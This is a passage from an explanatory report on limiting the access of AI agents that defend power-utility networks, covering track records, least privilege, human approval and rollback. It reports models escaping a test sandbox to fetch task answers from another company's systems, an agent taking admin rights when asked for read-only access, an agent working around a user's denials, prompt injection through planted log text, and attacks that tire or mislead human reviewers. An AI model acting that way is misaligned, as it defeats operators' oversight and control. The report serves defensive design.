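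Past evidence keeps some of its value when only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 scenarios driven safely in winter replace about 120 driven safely in summer. If the car has already driven 200 summer scenarios safely, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90% that it meets its target, but more winter driving would add little.

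The rate of about eight to one depends on the numbers in that example, so it would be a poor guide to moving a defender from one utility to another. But the calculation supports giving partial credit for a vendor's record elsewhere. If 100 utilities each report 300 clean patches, the combined 30,000 put the average failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A utility with unusual gateways could still have a much higher rate, because the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another, as Littlewood and Strigini note.

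The utility should also find out how the vendor looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm, how many patients it covered and for how long. A vendor that learns of failures only when customers complain will report fewer failures than one that inspects every action its system takes.

When the model changes, the utility keeps its archive of past cases, its test network and its staff's experience. It can run the new version on 3,000 old cases and have an analyst review only the decisions that differ from the old version's. If 2% differ, that is 60 cases. This works only if someone has already established the right answers for the old cases, because otherwise a mistake that both versions make goes unnoticed.

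### Building a record before the defender can act

A utility can collect a good deal of evidence without letting the defender change anything important. The easiest method is replay, in which the defender works through logs from past incidents and staff compare its decisions with what they now know. Replay can cover thousands of cases in days, but it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and the model's training data may have included accounts of famous incidents. The logs also show only what happened after the staff's decisions. If staff waited an hour to act and the defender would have isolated the machine at once, the logs can't show what would have happened next.

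A test range is an isolated copy of part of the network in which testers stage attacks and the defender has real control. Staff can see what its actions do, including the damage from a wrong one. A range is also the best place to measure how often the defender misses attacks, because real attacks are rare. If a utility has two intrusions in a year and the defender catches both, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 78%. Catching 60 varied attacks out of 60 on a test range would lower that bound to 5%. But a range, like the test benches that utilities use for patches, can't fully reproduce conditions in the field.

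In shadow mode, the defender runs on live data and records what it would have done while people make the real decisions. The utility can see the false alarms the defender raises on its network, including those caused by emergency maintenance or unusual storm traffic. A year in shadow mode requires little beyond staff time, and the defender's errors harm nobody. However, the record doesn't show what the defender's actions would have caused or how it would have responded to the results. It may correctly propose restarting a server, but nobody would learn that the server wouldn't have come back up.

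Finally, the utility can let the defender act on low-risk machines, such as training computers or a spare server, and see whether it causes restarts, failed installations or conflicts with other software. But an office computer runs different software from a control-center server, and an attacker may not target it. The utility could reduce the difference by choosing spare control equipment of the same model, though it might then have fewer actions to count.

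Moving from one stage to the next resembles how regulators can approve a new aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that flight tests cannot support confidence in an aircraft type over its whole working life, but may do so for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this idea into a method for expanding operation while keeping the risk acceptable.

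Littlewood and Strigini's prediction rule gives a rough size for each stage. If a utility starts with no opinion about the defender's reliability, the chance that the next *m* actions are clean after *n* clean ones is *n*/(*n* + *m*). For a 90% chance of finishing each stage without a failure, the utility can add only one new action for every nine in the record, so after 300 clean actions the next stage would cover about 33. Good prior evidence would justify larger stages. Without it, doubling the defender's workload after every clean stage would give each new stage only about a 50% chance of finishing without a failure.

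### What to count

A single total of failures doesn't distinguish wrong actions from missed attacks. A defender can avoid wrong actions by doing nothing, and can avoid missing attacks by isolating every machine that looks odd.

| Measure | What it includes | Count it against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Needless changes, and changes that were the wrong response | All actions |
| Missed threats | Attacks the defender failed to stop or report | All known attacks, real and staged |
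| Near misses | Wrong actions that did no damage because a backup or a person prevented it | All actions |
| Human overrides | Actions that staff refused or reversed | Actions that staff reviewed |
| Customer-minutes lost | Customers cut off, multiplied by minutes without service | Total for the period |

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show why needless interventions and missed dangers must be recorded separately. They consider a monitor that can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a dangerous maneuver. If its log records failures without recording which kind each was, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious.

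Deciding which actions were wrong can be hard. Salako and Muhammad note that when a car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Likewise, if a defender isolates a workstation and no attack follows, it may have stopped an intruder or interrupted an engineer. Staff have to work out from the earlier logs what would probably have happened if the defender hadn't acted, and should record how sure they are.

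Weighting outages by the number of customers affected distinguishes large failures from small ones. Cutting off 20,000 customers for 30 minutes counts as 600,000 customer-minutes, while cutting off 50 for 30 minutes counts as 1,500. But this measure misses serious events such as a complete loss of monitoring. A defender that caused every control-room software failure in NERC's 2024 records would have scored zero customer-minutes, because none of those failures cut off customers. The utility should treat such events as near misses, which also give it far more data than blackouts do.

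Override counts can also understate the defender's errors. If staff come to trust the defender and stop checking its work, overrides will fall even if its decisions get worse. A second analyst should therefore review a random sample of the actions that nobody questioned.

### A cloud network that extends authority with reliability

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) describes a system that already works this way. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, and the system repairs faults in the network of a major cloud provider with millions of customers. One AI agent classifies an incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The agents work from written procedures that the system derives by observing how engineers resolve similar incidents.

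The system has five levels of authority. At level 0 it recommends actions, at level 1 it acts after approval, and at level 2 it acts and reports what it did. At level 3 it handles approved categories of incident without human involvement, and at level 4 it can revise its own procedures.

An agent is promoted only if it meets set thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: the share of incidents it resolves correctly, how long it takes to resolve them, how many of its actions are unnecessary or incorrect, how often the system has to reverse its actions, and how often people override it. If failures in one category become too frequent, the agent loses authority for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only making suggestions.

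Malik reports that after several months, the system resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without help, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these actions visibly affected customers.

These results are encouraging, but Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell how strong the clean customer record is. A clean record over 300 actions would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while one over 30,000 would support a bound of 0.01%. Malik also omits the promotion thresholds, which another operator would need to copy the rule.

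A 5% rate of unnecessary action would mean up to 15 needless interventions at a utility with 300 cases a year. A cloud network can tolerate these because it has spare equipment, which the system checks for before acting. Fifteen needless restarts of a control-center server with one backup would be hard to accept. The published 5% covers only actions taken when none was needed, so it doesn't include incorrect repairs to real faults.

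The promotion rule would need changes for a security defender. None of the five measures directly counts incidents the system never noticed. The record also comes mainly from familiar faults, because the system passes unfamiliar ones to people. A capable intruder would try to create an unfamiliar one. For critical decisions, Malik requires agreement between several runs of AI models. That helps with random errors, but Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so several runs of similar models could make the same mistake. An agent at level 4 also changes its own procedures, so some of its record comes from procedures it no longer uses.

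A utility could make the demotion rule more precise by borrowing a method from medicine. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, set the acceptable rate of serious harm at 4%. Before the trial began, the researchers calculated how many serious events should make them consider stopping, such as two among the first 27 patients or three among the first 44. By the same calculation, a utility with a limit of 1% would withdraw a defender's authority after two harmful patches in about the first 110, or three in about the first 175. Setting these numbers in advance matters because the people who bought the defender will have reasons to call any failure a special case.

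## How can a defender's privileged access be limited?

A good track record can't rule out a rare disaster, so a utility also needs to limit the harm the defender can do when it goes wrong. The utility can replace root access with the few rights a task needs, and enforce those rights on machines the defender doesn't control.

### Breaking up root

Root combines many rights, most of which a patching agent never needs. On a control-center server they include:

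| Right that comes with root | Does a patching agent need it? |
|---|---|
| Read software versions and settings | Yes, through a read-only account |
| Replace program files | Only with packages that staff have approved |
| Restart programs or the machine | Only on a server that isn't in use |
| Run any command | No |
| Create accounts or change permissions | No |
| Change the firewall or security software | No |
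| Edit or erase logs | No |
| Use the server's connections to substations | No |

Installing a patch still requires root access, but the agent can send its request to a small installation service that has this access and accepts only a package name and a server name. The service checks both names against lists that staff maintain. It contains no language model, so engineers can test it like any other simple program.

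Suppose a utility wants an agent to patch 20 servers in its control center, arranged in ten pairs of one active server and one standby. The agent must not be able to change the settings of the grid's protective relays. The utility might write the agent's permission like this:

| Limit | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Machines | Patch servers on standby, but no login servers, engineering workstations or substation equipment |
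| Commands | Read versions, request an approved package, request a restart, run a health check |
| Hours | Tuesday to Thursday, 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., except during storms or high demand |
| Rate | One server at a time, two a day |
| Credentials | A new one for each server, which expires after an hour |
| Approvals | An engineer approves each package, and the control room agrees to each restart |

Staff switch over each pair of servers partway through patching, so the agent only patches a server while it is on standby. The job takes a little over three weeks. That fits within the 35 days that CIP-007-6 allows after the utility has evaluated a patch, but it is too slow if attackers are already using the flaw, so a staff member needs the authority to raise the patching rate.

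Engineers usually change relay settings from engineering workstations, which this agent can't reach. A firewall between the servers and the substations should also block the connections that carry settings. But the servers still have to send commands to breakers, so a malicious package could open breakers without changing any setting. The engineer's approval of each package is therefore the most important limit in the table.

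### Errors and takeovers

An instruction such as "never change relay settings" does not limit an AI defender in the same way, because the model may misread or ignore it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker could add a line to a log entry or a vendor's release notes claiming that a patch requires turning off the firewall. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

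ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that someone with few access rights can trick a program with many rights, called a "confused deputy", into acting for them. The logs then record a trusted account doing something it has permission to do, which delays detection.

A model can also break rules without an attacker's help. In July 2026, a model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, so a utility's safety shouldn't depend on a model following the rules.

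That month the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, to get the answer to their task. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the case is weak evidence of how often a deployed defender would do this. It is better evidence that a capable model can get through a barrier made of ordinary software.

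The installation service refuses requests to patch an active server, so the utility can prevent this action without predicting whether the agent would make a mistake, obey planted text or look for a shortcut.

### How each limit can fail

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its task needs. Accounts tend to accumulate extra rights because staff add them to solve urgent problems and nobody removes them later. An agent can also choose broader access than its task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. A utility could review its agent's rights every quarter, as it already does for its employees.

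Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use a stolen one. They help much less if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent can request new ones. The system that issues them should therefore check that there is an approved job, at that moment, for the server the agent asks to access. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only at startup and keep relying on that result. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) adds that temporary access has to arrive in time, or staff may set up unofficial workarounds.

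A list of allowed actions fails if one of them lets the agent do anything. Anthropic found that about 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved all uses of programs such as Python, which is nearly the same as approving every command. People write broad rules partly because narrow ones take work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The patching agent's list is narrow, but an approved package may contain an installation script that can run any command as root.

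Network zones restrict which machines can communicate. The patching agent could have its own zone, connected only to the installation service. CISA recommends a separate directory of accounts for OT, so that an intruder who takes over the office directory doesn't also control logins in the plant. It also warns that staff can misconfigure zones or write rules that allow too much traffic. Even a correctly configured zone doesn't stop a harmful request sent over a permitted connection, so the firewall would still pass a bad package that the engineer had approved.

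A cap on simultaneous changes limits the blast radius, the number of systems that one wrong action can affect. With a cap of two servers a day, a package that crashes every machine it reaches would disable at most two standby servers before staff could stop the work. But a slow fault such as a memory leak, or a patient attacker, could still reach all 20 servers before anyone noticed. The cap must apply to all copies of the agent combined, because five copies with separate caps of two could change ten servers a day. The utility should also cap updates to the defender itself, since CrowdStrike's faulty file was such an update.

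Using separate accounts to propose and execute changes prevents one compromised account from doing both. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act. Lazer and colleagues describe a similar proposal to give each agent one narrow function, to limit what it can do. The separation is weak if both roles use the same model and read the same text, because one planted instruction could mislead both. In the patching example, the executor is a plain program that never reads the release notes, so it cannot follow instructions planted in them.

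All these limits work only if the agent can't change the systems that enforce them. An agent with root on the machine that checks its permissions could turn the check off. The installation service, the credential system and the logs therefore belong on separate machines that the agent can't administer. The installation service is a valuable target because it has root on 20 servers, and people, not the agent, should patch it.

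The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. CISA advises sending records of privileged sessions out of the OT network, with no connection back. Good logs help only after a bad action, when staff can use them to find the cause and perhaps prevent another.

### Eight months without an unauthorized write

A team at Microsoft tested limits like these on the network of a major cloud provider. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system with more than 20 AI agents. The agents could read information about core systems and network devices but could not change them. When an agent decided that something needed repair, it requested the repair through a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers had written,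 reviewed and tested.

An authorization program checked each request at five levels, any of which could refuse it:

| Level | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The account must belong to an approved group |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device controller |
| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration |
| Value | It may not use the function on production systems |
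| Circumstances | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

The agent also acted on behalf of a specific person and could never exceed that person's rights. Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorized writes, and the system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. The check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough even for a defender that must act in seconds. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or a little more than one a day at the reported rate of 450 agent operations per day.

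The absence of unauthorized writes suggests that the permission checks worked as designed. It is poor evidence about the agents' judgment, because they had no permission to change the most important systems. An agent could still choose the wrong playbook, or run the right one on the wrong device, and the change would count as authorized. Playbooks ran 1,474 times during the measurement period, and Malik and colleagues don't report how many of those runs were mistaken. Malik's earlier paper reported unnecessary actions in under 5% of cases. If 5% of these runs were unnecessary, about 74 changes should not have been made, and none of them would be counted as unauthorized writes.

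The count also excludes any writes that bypassed the authorization program undetected, and any harm from reading. For example, an agent with permission to read the network map could reveal it to an attacker without writing anything.

The 47 blocked attempts are a small sample, so by the method used earlier for clean records, they show only that fewer than about 6% of such attempts would succeed. Many may have been accidental, since Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use tools they only imagined having. The paper doesn't report a test in which skilled testers tried to take over an agent and defeat the checks. Such a test would be more useful to a utility than another eight months without an incident.

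Malik and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that would matter in a control room. An agent has authority only while the person it acts for is logged in, so it may have none during an incident at night. A utility could address this by tying the agent to whoever is on duty. The rules about values also match patterns of text, so they can't express every condition. For example, they can exclude servers whose names begin with "prod" but can't check whether a server's partner is working.

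After the provider had the team responsible for each tool write the rules for it, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. This arrangement would suit a utility well, where relay engineers could write the rules that protect relays, provided they had help from someone who understands security.

### Stating the conditions in which a defender may act

Regulation of self-driving cars uses the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. A manufacturer might limit its system to highways in dry weather, for example. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, published in October, adapt this idea to automated defenders. Their domain is a set of permitted combinations:

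domain ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × actions

The combinations matter because separate lists of actions, machines and times would allow any listed action on any listed machine at any listed time. Suppose a utility lets its defender isolate office computers at any hour and restart standby servers on weekday mornings. With separate lists, the defender could also isolate a standby server at midnight.

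A defender's access can expand in an emergency. Kang and colleagues suggest that strong signs of ransomware, combined with recent proof that the relevant systems are trustworthy, might temporarily allow a defender to isolate a production machine that is normally off limits. This is useful during a real attack, but it also gives an intruder a reason to fake the signs of ransomware, so a utility should keep some machines off limits regardless of the evidence.

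SecODD also treats human oversight as something to measure. The utility estimates *P*, the probability that a qualified person could override the defender within a set time, from drills and response logs. If the engineer on call responded in time in 18 of 20 drills, *P* would be about 90%. After an incident, investigators would combine this with two yes-or-no questions:

*L* = *α* × (action outside the domain) + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × (required safeguards missing)

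Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and policymakers choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. A higher *L* means the organization using the defender bears more responsibility for the action. Kang and colleagues intend the formula to structure an investigation, not to calculate damages.

Two imagined incidents illustrate the method. In the first, a defender sees a critical server renaming many files during an approved migration, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The logs, the human override and the recovery plan all pass the audit, but the action falls outside the domain because nobody had given the defender the migration schedule. In the second, a defender locks out many users during maintenance, and it loses its authority to revoke credentials across a whole organization as a result of the audit.

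Both cases are thought experiments, so they don't show how often SecODD would prevent an outage. But the migration case shows that a rule about hours depends on an accurate calendar, and a utility's calendar may not include a storm that arrived early or a repair that ran late. This is a good reason for the control room to approve each restart, even when the written conditions already allow it.

### What governments advise

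CISA helped write three relevant guides. The December 2025 guide covers AI in OT. The April 2026 guide covers zero trust, an approach in which no account gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The May 2026 guide, from ASD's ACSC and its partners, covers AI agents in general.

| Guidance | Human oversight | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AI in OT | Keep a person in the loop when AI actively controls equipment | Send data out to the AI instead of giving it a standing connection into the OT network |
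| Zero trust for OT | Engineering, safety and operations staff review each change before managers authorize it | Grant temporary privileges through one monitored entry point, and keep emergency accounts |
| AI agents | A person approves high-impact actions, and people decide which actions those are | Grant minimum rights, with new credentials for privileged actions |

The advice on AI in OT is the hardest to reconcile with automatic patching, because an agent that only receives exported data can't install anything. The utility could place the agent outside the OT network and have it leave requests on a staging server between the two. The installation service, inside the network, would collect and check the requests, so the agent would have no direct connection to the servers it patches. CISA recommends a similar staging server for updates to security software.

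The emergency accounts are exempt from the other limits. CISA insists on them because strict access controls could otherwise lock an operator out of equipment when safety depends on reaching it. An attacker who obtained such an account through the defender could bypass the other limits, so the defender should not be able to read or use the account's password.

The three guides also differ on human oversight. The zero trust guide describes a review by several specialists, which can take days. The guidance on AI agents calls for a person to approve individual high-impact actions, which may take seconds. In the AI guide, CISA and its partners caution that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice them, so an operator who is present may still be unable to intervene.

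### How much does human approval add?

Waiting for approval does little harm when the task is a scheduled patch, but it can be far too slow during an intrusion, as in Booz Allen's simulated attack on an office network. Reviewers also tire and, after many harmless requests, start to approve by habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

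The human testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. However, Anthropic was arguing for removing these requests from its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. An engineer approving a restart in a control room has much more at stake and would probably be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

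Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, while their comments became fewer and shorter. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the AI code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

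Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to their files. Instead of a line of code, a control-room operator needs a description of what the command will do, such as "restart standby server 7 while server 8 stays active."

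An attacker can exploit the approval process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A defender under an attacker's control could write such a summary. The approval screen should therefore take its facts from the installation service rather than from the defender's description.

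A refusal also has to stop the agent from working around it. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) denied several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

The most promising remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, despite having more oversight. The paper models fatigue and doesn't test it on people, but Anthropic's results fit the argument. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may be because they examine plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

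The patching agent would request about 21 approvals for each patch, one for the package and 20 for the restarts, spread over three weeks. Staff could reasonably give each request some thought. If the agent had to ask before every command, they might face hundreds of requests.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, choosing people with the right expertise and dropping productivity targets that reward quick approval. Yu and colleagues suggest a second review whenever one reviewer has approved a long run of requests. A utility could also use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting fake dangerous requests to measure how many its own staff catch.

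When an attack has to be contained quickly, tightly capping what the defender can do alone may protect a utility better than requiring an approval that arrives too late. For example, the defender could disable up to two accounts an hour without asking, but never those of the control-room staff on duty, and would have to call a person before going further. An intruder who took over the defender could then not use it to lock out the whole company at once. But a real attack might involve more than two accounts, so someone must be available to take the call.

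## What can be undone after a wrong action?

Even a tightly limited defender will sometimes take a wrong action. Staff can re-enable a disabled account in a minute, but a server that crashes every time it starts may need a technician to fix it in person. Before granting access, a utility should know how it would undo each action it permits, and who could do so if the defender or the network failed.

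### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers spent days repairing their machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the company's tests and first updates had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never had to read the missing input.

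On July 19, CrowdStrike released an update that required a specific value in the 21st input. The company's validation program approved the update because the program also assumed there would be 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software looked for the 21st value in a list that held only 20 and read past the end of it. Windows crashed because the error occurred in a kernel driver.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists earlier successful releases among the company's reasons for trusting the faulty one. There had been four, and none of them had tested the 21st field. By the method used earlier for clean records, four successes establish only that the failure rate is below 53%.

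In testimony published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day and sent them to all customers at once. It already released new program code in stages but treated these updates as configuration data. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. An insurance company put the losses at $5.4 billion.

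A machine had to keep running long enough to download the corrected file. Many crashed first, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. According to Microsoft's *KB5042421*, that person might also need a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. A company whose keys were on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first.

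Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes a tool that automated the repair steps, but staff had to start each machine from special media, such as a USB drive. CrowdStrike introduced its own automated repairs on July 22. More than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29.

CrowdStrike then added a check that stops its software from reading past the end of the list. It now releases these updates first to its own machines, then to customers who volunteer to receive them early, and then to everyone else. Customers can delay or refuse them, although Meyers warned that delaying leaves a machine without the latest threat information. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and switch a machine to safe mode without human help. The company gives no figures on how often this works.

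The company kept its access to the kernel, arguing that attackers operate there too. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, where a crash should do less damage. Microsoft also offers remote repair for machines that can't start. Some of these remedies were old. Symantec, another security company, had adopted automatic rollback and gradual releases after a similar failure in 2007, as Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing.

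### Ways to undo a change

A **snapshot** is a saved copy of a machine's disk at one moment. Before a change, the backup system briefly pauses the server's databases to keep the copy consistent, then saves the disk. If the change goes wrong, staff stop the server, restore the saved disk and restart. This is easiest with virtual machines, because staff can replace the disk even when Windows won't start. CrowdStrike gave its cloud customers this option. Restoring a snapshot erases everything the server recorded after it was taken, including alarms and changes to accounts. Restoring a login server, for example, could reactivate the account of an employee who left that morning.

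Some gateways and controllers store two firmware images. If a gateway is running image A, the defender writes the new version over image B. The gateway checks the new version's digital signature, and the startup program tries B once while a hardware timer runs. If B starts and passes a health check, it becomes the permanent choice. If B freezes or crashes, the timer expires and the gateway restarts from A. This method needs twice the storage and a startup program that is never overwritten by updates. Such a gateway could recover from a defective file like the one the attacker loaded in Poland, unless the attacker overwrote both images. The health check should also cover the link to the control center, since a gateway can start normally and still be unreachable.

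**Settings that revert unless confirmed** suit firewalls and routers, where a mistake can lock out the person who made it. The device saves its old settings, starts a timer of perhaps ten minutes and applies the new ones. Staff or a separate monitoring program should then open a new connection, check that everything works and confirm the change, because a defender that misjudged the change may also misjudge the result. Without confirmation, the device restores the old settings. During an attack, however, an intruder can prevent confirmation by cutting the connection until the timer runs out, and the device will then remove the rule that was blocking them.

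A **staged rollout** reduces the number of machines staff must repair after a wrong action, though it doesn't undo the action itself. The defender changes a small group first, and a monitoring program compares those machines with the rest for a set time. If they stay healthy, the defender moves on to a larger group. If not, the rollout stops and staff reverse the change on the first group. The monitoring program must count a machine that stops responding as failed, because a crashed machine can't report an error. Capping the number of simultaneous changes also gives staff time to react.

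| Method | What starts the recovery | If the defender or the network is down |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A person | An administrator needs a separate login to the backup storage, or physical access to it |
| Two firmware images | A timer on the device | The device recovers alone, but a technician must visit if both images fail |
| Settings that revert | A timer on the device | The device recovers alone |
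| Staged rollout | The monitoring program or the control room | Machines should refuse the next change until they receive a signal that the last group is healthy |

At least two people on each shift should be able to start a recovery without the defender. They need accounts the defender can't disable, and recovery keys and instructions they can reach when the network is down. A small utility may keep printed copies in a safe.

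### Sorting actions by reversibility

The times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared utility.

| Action | How staff undo it | Time | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Delete the rule | Seconds to minutes | Commands and readings that didn't get through |
| Disable an account | Re-enable it | Minutes | Work that stopped in the meantime |
| Patch a server | Uninstall the patch or restore a snapshot | Minutes to hours | Missing records, and the original flaw |
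| Update controller firmware | Reload the old version, often on site | Hours to days | An interrupted physical process |
| Delete data | Restore a backup, if one exists | Hours, or never | Gaps since the last backup |

A defender rarely needs to delete anything, because it can usually quarantine a suspicious file instead. The effects of other actions depend on the machine and the circumstances. Blocking a substation's connection for two minutes during a storm could do more harm than loading bad firmware onto a spare controller. Disabling an account is easy to reverse only while someone else can still log in as an administrator. A utility should therefore classify combinations of action, machine and circumstances, as SecODD does when it defines where a defender may act.

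### What restoring software leaves undone

Suppose a defender wrongly restarts the controller that switches off a pump when a tank is full. Two minutes later the controller is running the right program again, but the pump kept running and the tank has overflowed. On the grid, an overloaded line could sag into a tree during a similar interruption. A generator that has disconnected must match the grid's frequency before it can reconnect.

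Operators can also lose information for good. When a control-room screen comes back, it shows the grid's present state. Some substation devices store the events of the past few minutes and send them later, but others discard them. Operators may have to phone substations or send crews to learn what happened.

The 2003 blackout shows how a seemingly successful restart can mislead staff. Alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working about two hours before the blackout spread, and the operators didn't know. Nearly an hour after the alarms failed, computer staff restarted the main server and saw that its programs were running. They didn't check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen. After any rollback on a control-room server, staff should send a test alarm and have an operator confirm seeing it.

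### When a safe state is the only fallback

A safe state is a condition in which staff can safely leave equipment after losing or giving up control of it. It is the only fallback when staff can't restore the software before the process becomes dangerous, or when they no longer trust the readings on their screens.

A conveyor belt is usually safe once it is switched off. A boiler needs its fuel shut off, but its water may have to keep circulating. Switching off a grid would cause the blackout that the utility is trying to prevent, and hospitals and water pumps would have to rely on backup power. Recovery would be slow because most large power stations need outside electricity to start, and operators have to reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced.

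A safer fallback is often to leave breakers in their current positions and let relays and generator controls respond locally, while crews operate the main substations by hand. The wind and solar sites in Poland kept generating in much this way after the grid companies lost remote control. This works only for a while, because demand changes and another line may fail. The utility should know how long it can wait and whether its crews can reach the substations in that time.

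The relays have to keep working in this situation, which is a strong reason not to give the defender access to them. Staff also need a way to cut off the defender's access without automatically reversing its recent changes, because reversing dozens of changes at once would be another untested change.

### Estimating the loss

A simple formula gives a rough cost for a bad change:

loss = systems affected × (time to notice + time to restore) × cost per hour

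Suppose a utility has 1,000 computers, a faulty patch crashes every machine that receives it, and each crashed machine costs the utility $100 an hour. Staff notice after an hour, and ten technicians then repair the machines by hand, each taking half an hour per machine. If all 1,000 machines crash, the repairs take 50 hours, and the average wait is about 25 hours. If the utility had patched only ten machines first, each technician would have had one machine to fix.

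| Rollout | Machines affected | Hours to notice | Average hours to restore | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,000 | 1 | 25 | $2,600,000 |
| First group only | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | $1,500 |

The staged rollout affects a hundredth as many machines but cuts the loss by a factor of more than 1,700, because the technicians aren't overwhelmed. The CrowdStrike outage overwhelmed technicians on a much larger scale. For a machine that took a day to repair, the 78 minutes before the company withdrew the file made up only about 5% of its downtime. If CrowdStrike had started with one machine in a thousand, about 8,500 would have crashed. The company would probably have noticed quickly, since the fault appeared soon after the file arrived.

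Staging, like caps on simultaneous changes, helps much less with slow faults such as memory leaks. The formula also treats the loss of any machine as equally harmful, but losing both servers in a pair does far more than twice the harm of losing one, so the two should be in different groups.

Waiting also leaves most of the machines exposed to the original flaw. Suppose the patch has a 1% chance of being faulty, so staging saves about $26,000 on average. If an attack costs $4 million and the patch stops three-quarters of attacks, as in the earlier break-even example, delaying the patch by two days on most machines is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is below about 0.4% a day. Above that, patching every machine at once is cheaper, though a utility might still refuse to risk all its control servers together.

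### Sentinel-RL acts alone only on reversible changes

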